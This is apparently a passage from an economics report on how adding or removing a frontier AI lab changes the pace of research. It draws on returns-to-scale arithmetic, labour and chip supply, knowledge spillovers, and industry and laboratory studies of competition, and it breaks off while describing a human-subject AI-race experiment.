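Gan gives every lab its own computing power, so a fourth lab raises the field's total by a third. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors instead make each newcomer draw on a fixed pool. Loury's firms, like Lee and Wilde's, can buy any amount of research without raising its price for anyone else, so a new firm takes no resources from its rivals, as in Gan's model. Part of the disagreement about an added lab therefore comes from different assumptions about where its chips, researchers, money and ideas come from.

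### Splitting a fixed pool

Even an entrant that takes all its inputs from rivals can speed up the field. Suppose *n* independent labs share a pool of inputs *K* equally, and each lab's hazard rate is its share raised to the power *b*. Total speed is then:

*H* = *n* · (*K*/*n*)^*b* = *K*^*b* · *n*^(1 − *b*)

The exponent *b* measures returns to scale. A value of 0.5 gives the square-root rule used in the earlier examples. At 1, speed is proportional to inputs. Above 1, a large lab gets more speed out of each chip than a small one.

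Going from three labs to four multiplies total speed by (4/3)^(1 − *b*). The field becomes 15 percent faster if *b* is 0.5, keeps the same speed if *b* is 1, and becomes 6 percent slower if *b* is 1.2. Each incumbent loses a quarter of its inputs, which slows it by 13 percent if *b* is 0.5 and by 29 percent if *b* is 1.2. The newcomer adds more speed than the incumbents lose in the first case, but less in the second.

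In practice, an entrant will take some inputs from rivals and bring others that the field would not have had. Let *m* be the share that is new, and suppose all four labs end up the same size. The offset is then 3 · (((4 − *m*)/3)^*b* − 1), which gives these results:

| New share of the entrant's inputs | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% faster, offset 46% | no change, offset 100% | 6% slower, offset 124% |
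| Half | 23% faster, offset 24% | 14% faster, offset 50% | 11% faster, offset 61% |
| All | 33% faster, offset 0% | 33% faster, offset 0% | 33% faster, offset 0% |

With proportional returns, the offset is the share of its inputs that the entrant took from rivals. Even when *b* is 1.2, the entrant speeds up the field if more than about 19 percent of its inputs are new. The entrant's research therefore completely replaces rivals' research only if inputs are scarce and returns do not diminish.

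### Returns to scale in frontier AI

Public data do not reveal *b* for AI labs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of a related quantity they call the return to research, which compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a lab needs less computing power to train a model to a given level. As a rough calibration, they assume efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes the return 1.

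In their model the return equals *b*/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the percentage by which the pace of discovery changes when existing efficiency is 1 percent higher. A return of 1 therefore does not mean that *b* is 1. If past discoveries make the next ones easier, with *f* at 0.5, a return of 1 implies that *b* is 0.5. If they make the next ones harder, with *f* at −0.2, it implies that *b* is 1.2. The same growth figures fit every column of the table.

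The return is also uncertain. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list for yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency run from 1.5-fold, for the first stage of training in small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples each year, the return could be from 0.4 to 2.1. Effort may be growing faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

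Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) give some support to increasing returns. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The same idea is therefore worth more to a lab with more chips, and the researchers conclude that algorithmic progress has helped well-equipped developers most.

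Their largest models had only about 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations. Most of the other improvements they tested saved about the same proportion of computing power at every scale. An idea that helps most at large scale may take little computing power to find. Researchers developed the transformer with roughly a ten-millionth of the computing power of a frontier training run in 2025. A field split into smaller labs might find such ideas just as quickly but use them less effectively.

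Data in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) support the form of the pool formula but not any particular value of *b*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computing power, so the time horizon is roughly a power of computing power. But this relationship describes how capable a finished model is, and a lab's chance of a breakthrough may follow a different power.

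Each lab also has to train its own final model, so adding labs duplicates this work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to final training runs in 2024. Suppose three labs share a fixed pool of computing power and each uses 10 percent of its share for a final run. If a fourth lab joins and every run stays the same size, final runs take 13 percent of the pool, and the amount left for experiments and other work falls by only 3.7 percent. Duplicated runs are therefore little reason to expect large increasing returns, although the 10 percent figure may have changed since 2024.

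*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) considers a version of its model in which progress depends on how many experiments a lab can run at close to frontier scale. As frontier models grow, a lab with the same chips can run fewer of these experiments. Data on four labs did not settle whether researchers can make up for missing chips. In one version of the model they can, and in the other a lab needs both in fairly fixed proportions. If the second version is right, an entrant that hires away a rival's researchers also leaves some of that rival's chips underused, which offsets more of what the entrant adds.

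None of this evidence excludes an exponent above 1, but it gives little reason to expect one far above it.

### Researchers

Skilled people are probably the hardest input to increase quickly. Using US wage data, Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that much of the extra money from increased government research funding went into higher salaries. This happened because most research spending goes to pay, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to higher pay. Pay rose most in fields tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

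Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30 to 50 percent too high. The subsidies also displaced private research, because firms that received no subsidy still had to pay their scientists more. *Rerouting the pork barrel* quotes his example of computer manufacturers without federal funding, which had to match electrical engineers' higher wages. Mining, civil and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise.

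A well-funded AI lab could affect its rivals the way those subsidies affected computer manufacturers. The effect on research would probably be smaller, because pay is a smaller part of an AI lab's costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

When a lab starts hiring, it pushes up pay, which draws people into the field and makes rivals hire fewer researchers. If each 1 percent rise in pay brings in η percent more researchers and makes rivals hire *d* percent fewer, then about η/(η + *d*) of the entrant's researchers are new to the field.

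*Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) estimates η by linking US patent applications from 1970 to 2019 to stock market prices. A 1 percent rise in the value of patents in a field attracted 0.14 percent more inventors to it. The figure was 0.17 percent before 1996 and 0.07 percent afterwards. If rivals cut their hiring by 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in pay, about 12 percent of an entrant's researchers would be new to the field, or 7 percent with the later figure. If rivals cut their hiring by 0.3 percent instead, the full-period figure implies that 32 percent would be new.

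These figures may be too low for AI. They measure how inventors in all fields respond to the value of patents, which is only a stand-in for pay. Frontier labs can also recruit from universities and from software firms that are not in the race. According to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues, total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the labs could not have grown that fast by hiring only from one another. Very large pay rises could also have produced this growth, so it doesn't prove that people join easily. The estimates also cover all staff, not only researchers.

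Incumbents may raise researchers' wages to deter entrants. In the model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, an incumbent sets the wage first, and entrants then hire from the researchers who remain. Suppose an innovation would be worth 10 to an entrant after its entry cost, and each entrant hires one researcher. At a wage of 1, an entrant needs a 10 percent chance of success to break even. If the incumbent raises the wage to 1.5, the entrant needs a 15 percent chance, and some entrants give up.

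In their data, industries where incumbents spend more on research have fewer new firms and slower productivity growth, especially where the supply of researchers responds little to pay. These correlations hold only for short-run differences in supply, since higher pay draws more people into research over longer periods. If AI incumbents behave the same way, their research budgets could jump after a rival appears only because they are paying the same people more.

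### Chips and money

An entrant that buys chips this quarter probably outbids another buyer, since factories take time to expand. Total AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If a fourth lab took a quarter of the chips that three others hold, each incumbent would, at that growth rate, have as many chips as before within about three months.

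Even when the field is growing fast, the entrant adds chips to it only if its orders lead manufacturers and data centre builders to supply more than they otherwise would. Growth alone is not enough because the incumbents would also have grown without the entrant, so they are still a quarter smaller than they would have been and about three months behind their old path.

Whether an entrant adds computing power or takes it from rivals depends on what limits the supply. Cunningham and colleagues warn that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit it. If electricity is the limit, the total is close to fixed, and a new lab's data centre may use power that a rival's would have used. If manufacturers could make more chips and lack only the orders, most of the entrant's chips will eventually add to the total.

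An entrant is most likely to add money, rather than chips, researchers or ideas. Frontier labs' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still fund most of their spending. An investor who backs a new lab might otherwise have invested outside AI, so the lab need not shrink its rivals' budgets. It may take some of their customers, but that does little immediate damage to research that investors fund. However, new money can go to higher pay for the same researchers, as it did with the subsidies Goolsbee studied, or to higher prices for the same chips.

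Together, these estimates give a wide range. If a third of an entrant's costs go to researchers and the rest to chips, and 12 percent of the researchers are new, then about 4 percent of its inputs are new when none of the chips are, and about 71 percent when all of them are. Across that range, a fourth lab makes the field 16 to 27 percent faster when *b* is 0.5, and between 4 percent slower and 19 percent faster when *b* is 1.2.

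The bottom of this range is probably too low beyond the first year or so, because frontier labs hire from outside the race and chip production is growing. The evidence therefore favours a partial offset, in which rivals lose some but not all of what the entrant gains. An entrant that starts in a severe shortage may take nearly all of its resources from rivals for a while.

### Ideas that reach rivals

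An entrant can also speed up its rivals without changing how much they spend. A researcher who moves to a new lab brings knowledge that the old employer also keeps. Unlike a chip, an idea can therefore help the entrant without being lost to the rival.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe several ways in which ideas travel between AI labs.

- **Published methods.** Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google in generative AI.
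- **Open weights.** A lab can release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run the model and build on it. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama.
- **Distillation.** A developer trains a model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
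- **Proof that an approach works.** A product can show rivals that a method is worth pursuing even if its maker keeps the details secret.

DeepSeek received ideas from rivals and then passed some on. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had built the model, but the release showed that the approach could work at scale. Four months later, DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its weights and an account of its training methods. Meta reportedly set up teams to study DeepSeek's techniques.

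So even a lab that starts behind the leaders can give them useful ideas. Copying also helps a weak entrant catch up. That matters because, in the earlier example of a race with several steps, only an entrant level with the leaders brought the date forward by much.

Leaks do not remove every lead. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, large investments and practical knowledge that is hard to write down. An AI lab that gets a rival's ideas but lacks the chips to use them may still fall behind.

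An idea that an entrant shares can matter more than whether its inputs are new or taken from rivals. Suppose a fourth lab draws all its inputs from a fixed pool and *b* is 1.2, so that the field slows by 6 percent. If the new lab publishes a method that makes every lab's chips 5 percent more productive, the loss disappears. Some methods raise productivity far more. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of a model for each input, double training efficiency. When *b* is 0.5, doubling every lab's effective computing power makes the field 41 percent faster, which is more than a fourth lab adds in the table with entirely new inputs.

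An entrant's new method speeds up research only until somebody else would have found it. If efficiency triples each year, the field doubles it about every seven and a half months anyway. The gain may also be smaller if progress depends on experiments at close to frontier scale. Whitfill and Wu note that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for these experiments and for the frontier model by the same proportion, so a lab that also builds a larger frontier model cannot run more near-frontier experiments than before.

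### What labs learn from a rival's success or failure

In the race models described earlier, every firm knows how hard the problem is. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) lets firms be unsure. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm falls behind and is less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it thought, which is a reason to continue. Earlier models contained only the first effect. With the second, a firm that has fallen behind may speed up instead of dropping out.

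Such news can raise speed at the same total effort. Suppose a lab divides its resources equally between two approaches, only one of which can succeed. When a rival's release shows which one works, the lab moves everything to it. This doubles the lab's resources on the right approach, so its chance of success per month rises by 41 percent when *b* is 0.5 and doubles when *b* is 1. The reaction to o1 fits this pattern, since Arbel and Tokson describe competitors redirecting their work towards a confirmed target.

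A lab can delay a release to keep rivals from learning this. Choi suggests that the same concern may explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation. A lab could use a breakthrough internally for months, and its rivals would gain nothing from it until they saw a product or heard a rumour.

*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that grow more pessimistic as time passes without a success, and that cut their research or leave the race. At a given level of pessimism, each firm tends to put in more effort when it has more competitors, but the number of competitors also changes how quickly firms grow pessimistic.

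Suppose everyone starts with a 50 percent belief that an approach can work and that, if it can, each lab has a hazard rate of success of 0.4 a year. After a year without success, the belief falls to 23 percent with three labs and to 17 percent with four. The fourth lab therefore makes its rivals give up sooner, which saves time if the approach can't work but delays the discovery if it can.

### Full publication

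Sharing ideas freely may also weaken the incentive to race. In Gan's model, ideal open source means that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All labs then work from the same frontier, so working faster doesn't put a lab ahead or improve its chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research also advances the frontier for everyone, so each lab weighs the full added danger against its own gain from finishing sooner.

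The result is the pace the labs would choose together, at which only 0.06 percent of their computing power goes to capability research. The condition that sets this pace does not depend on the number of labs, so one more lab would not change the pace. If pooling findings made research more productive, the labs would do correspondingly less of it.

This result holds only if labs publish everything immediately, and Gan lists three ways reality differs from the model. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes. Labs also keep some research private, which restores a reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

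The delay is long enough to matter. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, written about two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, reports an estimate from Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT. Citing the research organization Epoch AI, he said the best open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones. He thought the gap was shrinking because much of the progress now comes from further training of existing models, which takes less time than building a new one.

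With Gan's numbers, a lab three months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 39 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A six-month lead raises the chance to 44 percent. So a lab can still gain a good deal by arriving first, even if open models catch up within half a year. Longpre expected customers to keep choosing the leading closed models for difficult work, which would make the head start worth more.

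Publishing on today's terms therefore probably speeds up the field, because rivals get the ideas within months and each lab keeps most of its incentive to be first. An entrant that publishes its methods may add more to the field's speed than its own hazard rate, even if it took many of its chips and researchers from rivals.

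## What other industries did when a competitor entered or left

Economists can't observe the same industry both with and without a particular competitor, but in a few cases they have estimated the difference. Some fit a model to an industry's records, remove a firm from the model and solve it again. This isolates the effect of removing the firm, but the result depends on how accurate the model is. Others study what the remaining firms do after a merger, or after a sudden event puts one rival ahead. These studies observe how firms actually behave, but other things usually change at the same time.

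### Intel without AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies Intel and AMD, which together sold about 95 percent of the processors in personal computers at the time. It uses quarterly data on prices, costs, market shares and speed tests from 1993 to 2004. In its model, each firm sets its price and research budget every quarter, and spending more on research makes a step up in quality more likely. The firm that is behind improves more easily because it can learn from the leader. Buyers choose whether to buy a new processor now or wait for a better one.

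Goettler and Gordon (2011) fitted a model of competition between Intel and AMD to market data. They then solved it again, first without AMD and then with AMD replaced by a second firm as capable as Intel.

| | Intel and AMD | Two firms like Intel | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality steps per quarter by the best processor | 0.599 | 0.501 | 0.624 |
| Average price | $194 | $147 | $297 |
| Research spending by all firms per quarter | $830 million | $652 million | $1,672 million |

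Without AMD, the best processors would have improved 4.2 percent faster. Performance doubled about every seven quarters in those years, so each doubling would have come almost four weeks sooner. To get this small gain, Intel would have spent twice as much on research as the two firms spent together. Buyers would still have been worse off, by about $12 billion a year, because prices would have been about 50 percent higher.

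AMD's presence slows the field in this simulation, so its offset is above 100 percent. This happens because processors do not wear out. Goettler and Gordon cite an estimate that 82 percent of computer purchases in 2004 were replacements, so Intel had to compete with the chips it had already sold. A monopolist has to offer something clearly better to sell another chip, and it can charge more for the upgrade because no rival undercuts it.

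An equally capable rival would have slowed progress even more, to 16 percent below the pace with AMD. The escape-competition effect predicts the opposite for evenly matched firms. Two firms as capable as Intel would cut prices so far that research would be less profitable. Each would also have less to lose by falling behind, because it could expect to learn from the other and regain the lead later.

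The result would reverse if first-time buyers had arrived much faster than they did, or if buyers had cared much more about quality and less about price. In either case, Intel alone would have innovated less than Intel and AMD together. Goettler and Gordon's estimates are far from the second case. The result also reverses if firms ignore how today's prices affect later upgrades.

AMD was selling processors throughout the period, so the data don't show how Intel would have behaved without it. The estimated 4.2 percent change in pace is also too small to detect in the raw data. Intel's best processor got about 10 percent faster in an average quarter, and the gains varied by slightly more than that from quarter to quarter. The estimated change would move the average by about 0.4 percentage points, but 48 quarters with this much variation give the average only to within about 1.5 points. The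 sign and size of the effect therefore come from the model's description of buyers and firms.

### Disk drives, from a dozen makers to three

About a dozen companies made hard disk drives in the mid-1990s, and three were left twenty years later. Igami and Uetake (2020) estimated a model of this decline in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*. In each period, at most one firm gets a turn to leave, invest in its productivity, try to buy a rival or carry on as before. Igami and Uetake inferred each firm's production cost from its market share, since a firm that sells more of the same product at the same price probably makes it more cheaply. In the model, an innovation lowers that cost by one step.

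In a 2016 draft, Igami and Uetake reported that a firm's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three. Arrow's replacement effect weakens a monopolist's incentive, while two or three firms have to get ahead of each other. Beyond three firms, the incentive keeps rising slowly for the most productive firms and in the early years, stays flat for middling firms, and often falls for weak firms and in the late years, when a firm may have to quit anyway. In a post for LSE's business blog, they describe the whole curve as a plateau, with gains tapering off beyond four or five firms.

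The plateau is in each firm's effort, not the industry's total. A fourth firm that leaves its rivals' effort unchanged still speeds up the industry by a third. The total would level off only if each firm reduced its effort as others joined, and in this model mainly weak firms in a declining market do that.

In slides presented in 2019, Igami and Uetake simulate the industry under different merger rules. Each rule blocks mergers once the number of firms has dropped to a threshold. A threshold of one allows every merger, including a merger to monopoly. In practice, US regulators used a threshold of about three.

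| Threshold at which regulators block mergers | Average number of firms | Total innovations | Average position of the best technology on the model's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.80 | 45.5 | 13.62 |
| 2 | 6.12 | 47.8 | 13.71 |
| 3 | 6.24 | 48.8 | 13.73 |
| 6 | 6.46 | 50.5 | 13.75 |

The number of innovations divided by the average number of firms is about 7.8 in every row, so extra firms added innovations roughly in proportion to their number. The best technology hardly changed, so most of the extra innovations probably came from firms catching up. For anyone interested in when the most advanced AI system will arrive, the last column matters more than the one before it.

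For this report, the model has an important gap because it takes the industry's main technical advance as given. The amount of data that fits on a disk doubled about every 12 months, and Igami and Uetake assume that this would have happened however many firms there were. They estimate only how competition affected the cost of making drives. Their data also contain only one new entrant, so the curve is based almost entirely on firms leaving. Entrants were more common between 1981 and 1998, when they innovated faster than incumbents, according to *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011).

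### Rivals in drug research

Drug research is closer to a textbook patent race, since several companies may look for a treatment for the same disease and the first to find one can patent it. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used internal data from ten large drug companies, broken down by research programme, to check whether a company spends more on a programme because its rivals do.

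Such a test has to account for news that reaches every company. If a scientific discovery makes heart drugs easier to find, all ten companies will spend more on heart drugs, and it will look as though they are reacting to each other. After allowing for shared scientific opportunities, Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak link between one company's spending and its rivals', and so little sign of racing. An offset near zero would produce this pattern. Shared news also makes it hard to tell from AI labs' budgets whether the labs are reacting to each other, because those budgets have all grown at once.

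*Competition and Innovation Revisited* (Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, 2024) studies what happens to rival drug projects when one project gains a lead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can designate a drug as a breakthrough therapy, which speeds up its development and review. The paper treats the designation as a partly random shock to a contest between evenly matched projects, and tracks rivals developing the same kind of treatment. Following individual projects avoids a weakness of the British patent study, which averaged over whole industries.

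Rivals generally respond most strongly where the market was moderately competitive before the designation, and less where it had little competition or a great deal. This pattern changes with how close a rival project is to the leading edge, which the study measures by whether the project uses one of the designated drug's technologies. That supports the view that reactions depend on how close the rivals are. However, the number of competitors stays the same when a drug wins the designation, so the study measures how rivals react when one of them pulls ahead. In AI, that would be more like a surprise release by an existing lab than the founding of a new one.

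### Mergers as a competitor removed

A merger reduces the number of competitors by one, and competition authorities have documented many mergers. But the merged firm owns both sets of laboratories. Lefouili and Madio (2024) point out in *Market Structure and Investments* that counting competitors misses the main feature of a merger, which is that two firms start to coordinate their decisions.

Giulio Federico, Gregor Langus and Tommaso Valletti argued in 2017 that this coordination lowers innovation. Suppose two firms are trying to develop the same new product. A research programme costs 2.5 and has a 40 percent chance of success. A firm that succeeds alone earns 10, and if both succeed, competition leaves each with 2. If both run a programme, each expects to earn 0.4 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.72. This is more than the programme costs, so both run one, and the chance that at least one succeeds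 is 64 percent.

If the two firms merge, the second programme is useful only when the first one fails. It adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 2.4 in expected income, which is less than it costs, so the merged firm closes it and the chance of a discovery falls to 40 percent. As separate firms, each expected some income from taking half the market if both succeeded, but the merged firm gains nothing by taking customers from itself. In the full model, other firms in the industry do more research after the merger, which offsets part of the loss, but total innovation still tends to fall.

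Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo replied in 2018 that a merger in the same model can increase innovation by preventing duplicated research. In the example, both firms succeed 16 percent of the time, and the second discovery adds nothing. If a larger programme with an 80 percent chance of success cost 5.5, neither firm would choose it while they compete, because each would expect to earn only 5.44 from it. The merged firm would expect to earn 8, which leaves 2.5 after costs, compared with 1.5 from one small programme. It would therefore run the large programme, and the chance of a discovery would rise from 64 to 80 percent.

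The two sides disagree on whether one large programme does better than two small ones. Lefouili and Madio add that the kind of improvement matters. A better product takes customers from a rival even if nobody changes their prices, whereas a cheaper production process hurts the rival only if it leads to lower prices. AI labs compete mainly on how capable their models are. A merger between two of them would therefore remove a direct motive to improve, because the customers they had been taking from each other would now all belong to one firm.

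### What firms did after they merged

The disk drive industry also had actual mergers, which took it from five makers to three in 2012. Seagate bought Samsung's disk business, Western Digital bought Hitachi's, and Toshiba bought some factories that regulators made Western Digital sell. In *Mergers and innovation*, Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021) compared what the three remaining makers did with an estimate of what they would have done without the mergers. They based the estimate on 41 companies that hold patents in flash memory, another way of storing data, and used eight of those companies for the results on products.

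Research spending rose by about 2.5 percentage points of revenue at Seagate and Western Digital. Toshiba does not publish separate figures for disks. Patents fell at all three firms, by about five per firm each quarter. Seagate released about four more new models a quarter than expected, Toshiba about one more, and Western Digital about five fewer, so the average effect on new models was almost zero. Bennato and colleagues think patents fell because the firms no longer duplicated each other's research or took out patents just to block rivals.

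The survivors appear to have made up for the two lost competitors, but conditions set by regulators make this hard to interpret. The Chinese authority ordered Western Digital to run Hitachi's business separately for two years and forbade it to cut research spending. Western Digital therefore had to keep paying for duplicate operations, and its higher spending produced no extra new models. Seagate's order lasted one year and required it to spend at least $800 million a year on research, which was less than it was already spending. Seagate's rise in research spending is therefore better evidence that a merged firm may choose to do more.

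The comparison group is also a weak point. It has only eight firms in the results on new models, and flash memory was at an earlier stage of development than disks. Bennato and colleagues argue that flash drives and disks served mostly different purposes, but flash firms may still have had other reasons to change their spending after 2012.

Bennato and colleagues review studies of many mergers, which give mixed answers. Three studies of drug companies, covering 165, 27 and 65 mergers, all found that innovation fell on average. Other studies found that research spending or the number of patents rose after mergers. One study of US medical devices and photographic equipment found more patents, but of lower quality. These averages may hide opposite results within one industry, like those of Seagate and Western Digital.

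### Which findings could carry over to AI

The Intel result probably applies least well to frontier AI. Most customers rent access to an AI model and pay for what they use, so a lab does not have to persuade them to replace something they own. Many are buying for the first time, and many care more about quality than price. Goettler and Gordon find that competition speeds up innovation under these conditions. One exception is that labs compete with open-weight models released earlier, much as Intel competed with its old chips.

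The disk drive model covers the right range of firm numbers for AI, where the question is what a fourth or fifth lab adds. Firms in the model kept up their effort as rivals joined if they were productive and had future profits worth defending. Leading AI labs are in a growing market, so they more closely resemble the disk makers of the late 1990s than those of the 2010s. This points to an offset near zero or slightly negative. The evidence is weak because the model leaves out advances in storage density, and AI labs compete over advances of that kind.

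Marshall and Parra find that the pace of innovation always rises with the number of sellers if the gap between the leader's profit and a follower's does not shrink when another seller joins. If the gap shrinks, the pace may rise or fall. With enough data on profits, researchers could check whether the gap shrinks in AI, but it is hard to measure because labs spend heavily ahead of their revenue and investors cover the difference.

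Fast product cycles should not be much of an obstacle to studying competition among AI labs. Intel and AMD released new products and changed prices nearly every quarter, and the model of their rivalry uses quarterly periods. A short cycle should make an AI lab's reaction to a rival visible within months, whereas Bennato and colleagues had to allow for delays of up to two years after the hard disk mergers.

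Shared suppliers are a bigger problem. In the processor and disk models, a firm can do more research by spending more, so neither could have shown an entrant slowing its rivals by taking scarce inputs from them, as a new AI lab may.

The models also assume that firms know what they are competing for. In Igami and Uetake's model, disk makers even know that their market will close at the end of 2025. Drug companies are a closer match for AI labs, since neither knows whether a project will work or what it will earn. When a drug receives a breakthrough designation, rivals learn that they have fallen behind and that a method works, as other labs did when OpenAI released o1. The finding that responses depend on shared technology may therefore be the most useful one to test in AI, where labs of all sizes build on the transformer.

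A merger of two AI labs would test the argument about duplicated research. The example in which a merger helps assumes that 2.2 times the money buys about three times the research speed, or an exponent *b* of about 1.5. The evidence on AI gave little reason to expect an exponent far above 1. A merger is therefore more likely to slow the field than to speed it up, unless each lab was too small to run the experiments it needed.

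## What players do in experiments when a competitor is added

In a laboratory, unlike in a real industry, researchers can run the same race with three players and with four while keeping the prize, costs and rules fixed. They can also calculate what a player who cares only about earnings would do and compare that with what people choose.

### More players in a race with random success

Isaac and Reynolds (1988), in *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, ran a race in which luck partly decided who made the invention. All players chose their research investment once, at the same time. Larger groups invested more in total. According to a summary of the experiment in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014), each player invested less as the number of contestants grew. The existing players' cuts therefore offset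 some, but not all, of the money the added player invested. Average choices were close to the equilibrium.

Players committed all their spending at the start, so this result supports Loury's prediction. It doesn't test Lee and Wilde's prediction, because players couldn't stop paying once a rival had succeeded. Aghion and colleagues also describe a 2010 experiment by Darai and others in which players invested in research and then competed in a market. Again, each player invested less in a larger group, but the group's total investment was higher.

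### Spending above the predicted level

Many contest experiments leave out time. In a lottery contest, a player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, and nobody gets their money back. This is Loury's race without discounting and with speed proportional to spending. In an all-pay auction, the biggest spender always wins, as Gilbert and Newbery assumed, and the losers still pay.

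With a prize of 100, *n* players who maximize their expected earnings would each spend 100(*n* − 1)/*n*² in the lottery and an average of 100/*n* in the auction.

| Players | Lottery: spending of each | Lottery: total | Lottery: offset of the newest player | Auction: average spending of each | Auction: total | Auction: offset of the newest player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | – | 50 | 100 | – |
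| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 25% | 33.3 | 100 | 100% |
| 4 | 18.8 | 75 | 56% | 25 | 100 | 100% |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 69% | 20 | 100 | 100% |

In the auction, theory predicts that the other players cut their spending by as much as a newcomer adds, so the total stays the same. In experiments, players tend to spend more than predicted when there are more than two of them, but not necessarily when there are two. If two players spend 50 each, as predicted, but three spend 45 each instead of the predicted 33.3, adding the third raises total spending from 100 to 135. The first two cut their spending by 10 in total, which offsets 22 percent of the newcomer's 45 instead of the predicted 100 percent.

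People also tend to spend more in lottery contests than the models predict. This changes the offset only if the percentage they overspend by depends on the number of players. If groups of three and four both overspend by 20 percent, the fourth player's offset is still 56 percent. If three players overspend by 20 percent and four by 40 percent, it drops to 5 percent. Enjoyment of winning would not change the offset, because it acts like a larger prize, which raises spending by the same proportion in a group of any size. Overspending alone therefore doesn't show that people react to one more rival differently than the models predict.

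Players in these contests also differ from one another more than theory predicts. Averaging over many groups hides these differences. But frontier AI has only a few labs, so a single lab that reacts unusually could change the pace of the whole field.

### Level players and laggards

Aghion and his co-authors tested the step-by-step model behind the inverted U with students in Zurich. They paired the students and varied how much the two earned when their technology was level. Level players earned 100 points each per round without competition and nothing under full competition. When one player was ahead, the leader earned 200 points and the laggard nothing.

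In each round, one player could buy a chance of moving up a step. A 20 percent chance cost 24 points and a 40 percent chance cost 96. A player who was behind got an extra 30 percentage points of chance for free, to represent copying. Long games had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, and short games had an 80 percent chance. The analysis compared only first-round choices, because starting positions were assigned at random.

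Players who were level invested more when competition was tougher, as the escape-competition effect predicts. The table compares their average choices with what two players who maximize their expected earnings would choose under the same rules.

| Game | Competition | Chance of success that level players bought | Chance that maximizes earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | None | about 28% | 17% |
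| Long | Full | about 38% | 35% |
| Short | None | about 22% | 10% |
| Short | Full | about 28% | 19% |

Full competition should have roughly doubled investment but raised it by only about a third, mainly because players already invested far too much without competition. An AI lab that already invests more in research than its profits justify may likewise have less room to speed up when a rival catches up.

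Laggards invested less under full competition (the Schumpeterian effect), and the drop was larger in short games. Under full competition, a laggard that catches up earns nothing until it takes the lead, and short games rarely last that long.

In a second experiment, 118 students played for 50 rounds. Every pair started level, and the two players took turns investing. Tougher competition left fewer pairs level and raised total innovation, which matches the rising side of the inverted U. Another experiment, by Sacco and Schmutzler in 2011, varied how similar two firms' products were and found a U shape instead, with investment lowest at intermediate levels of competition.

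None of these pairs gained a third player. Aghion and his co-authors considered varying the number of players, but changed the profits directly to isolate the effect of lower profits. Like the model, the experiment therefore can't show the effect of adding a player.

### Two people in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of people to play companies in a technology race. Each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps forward and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the players didn't know in advance when it would end.

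The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves the winner had made, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

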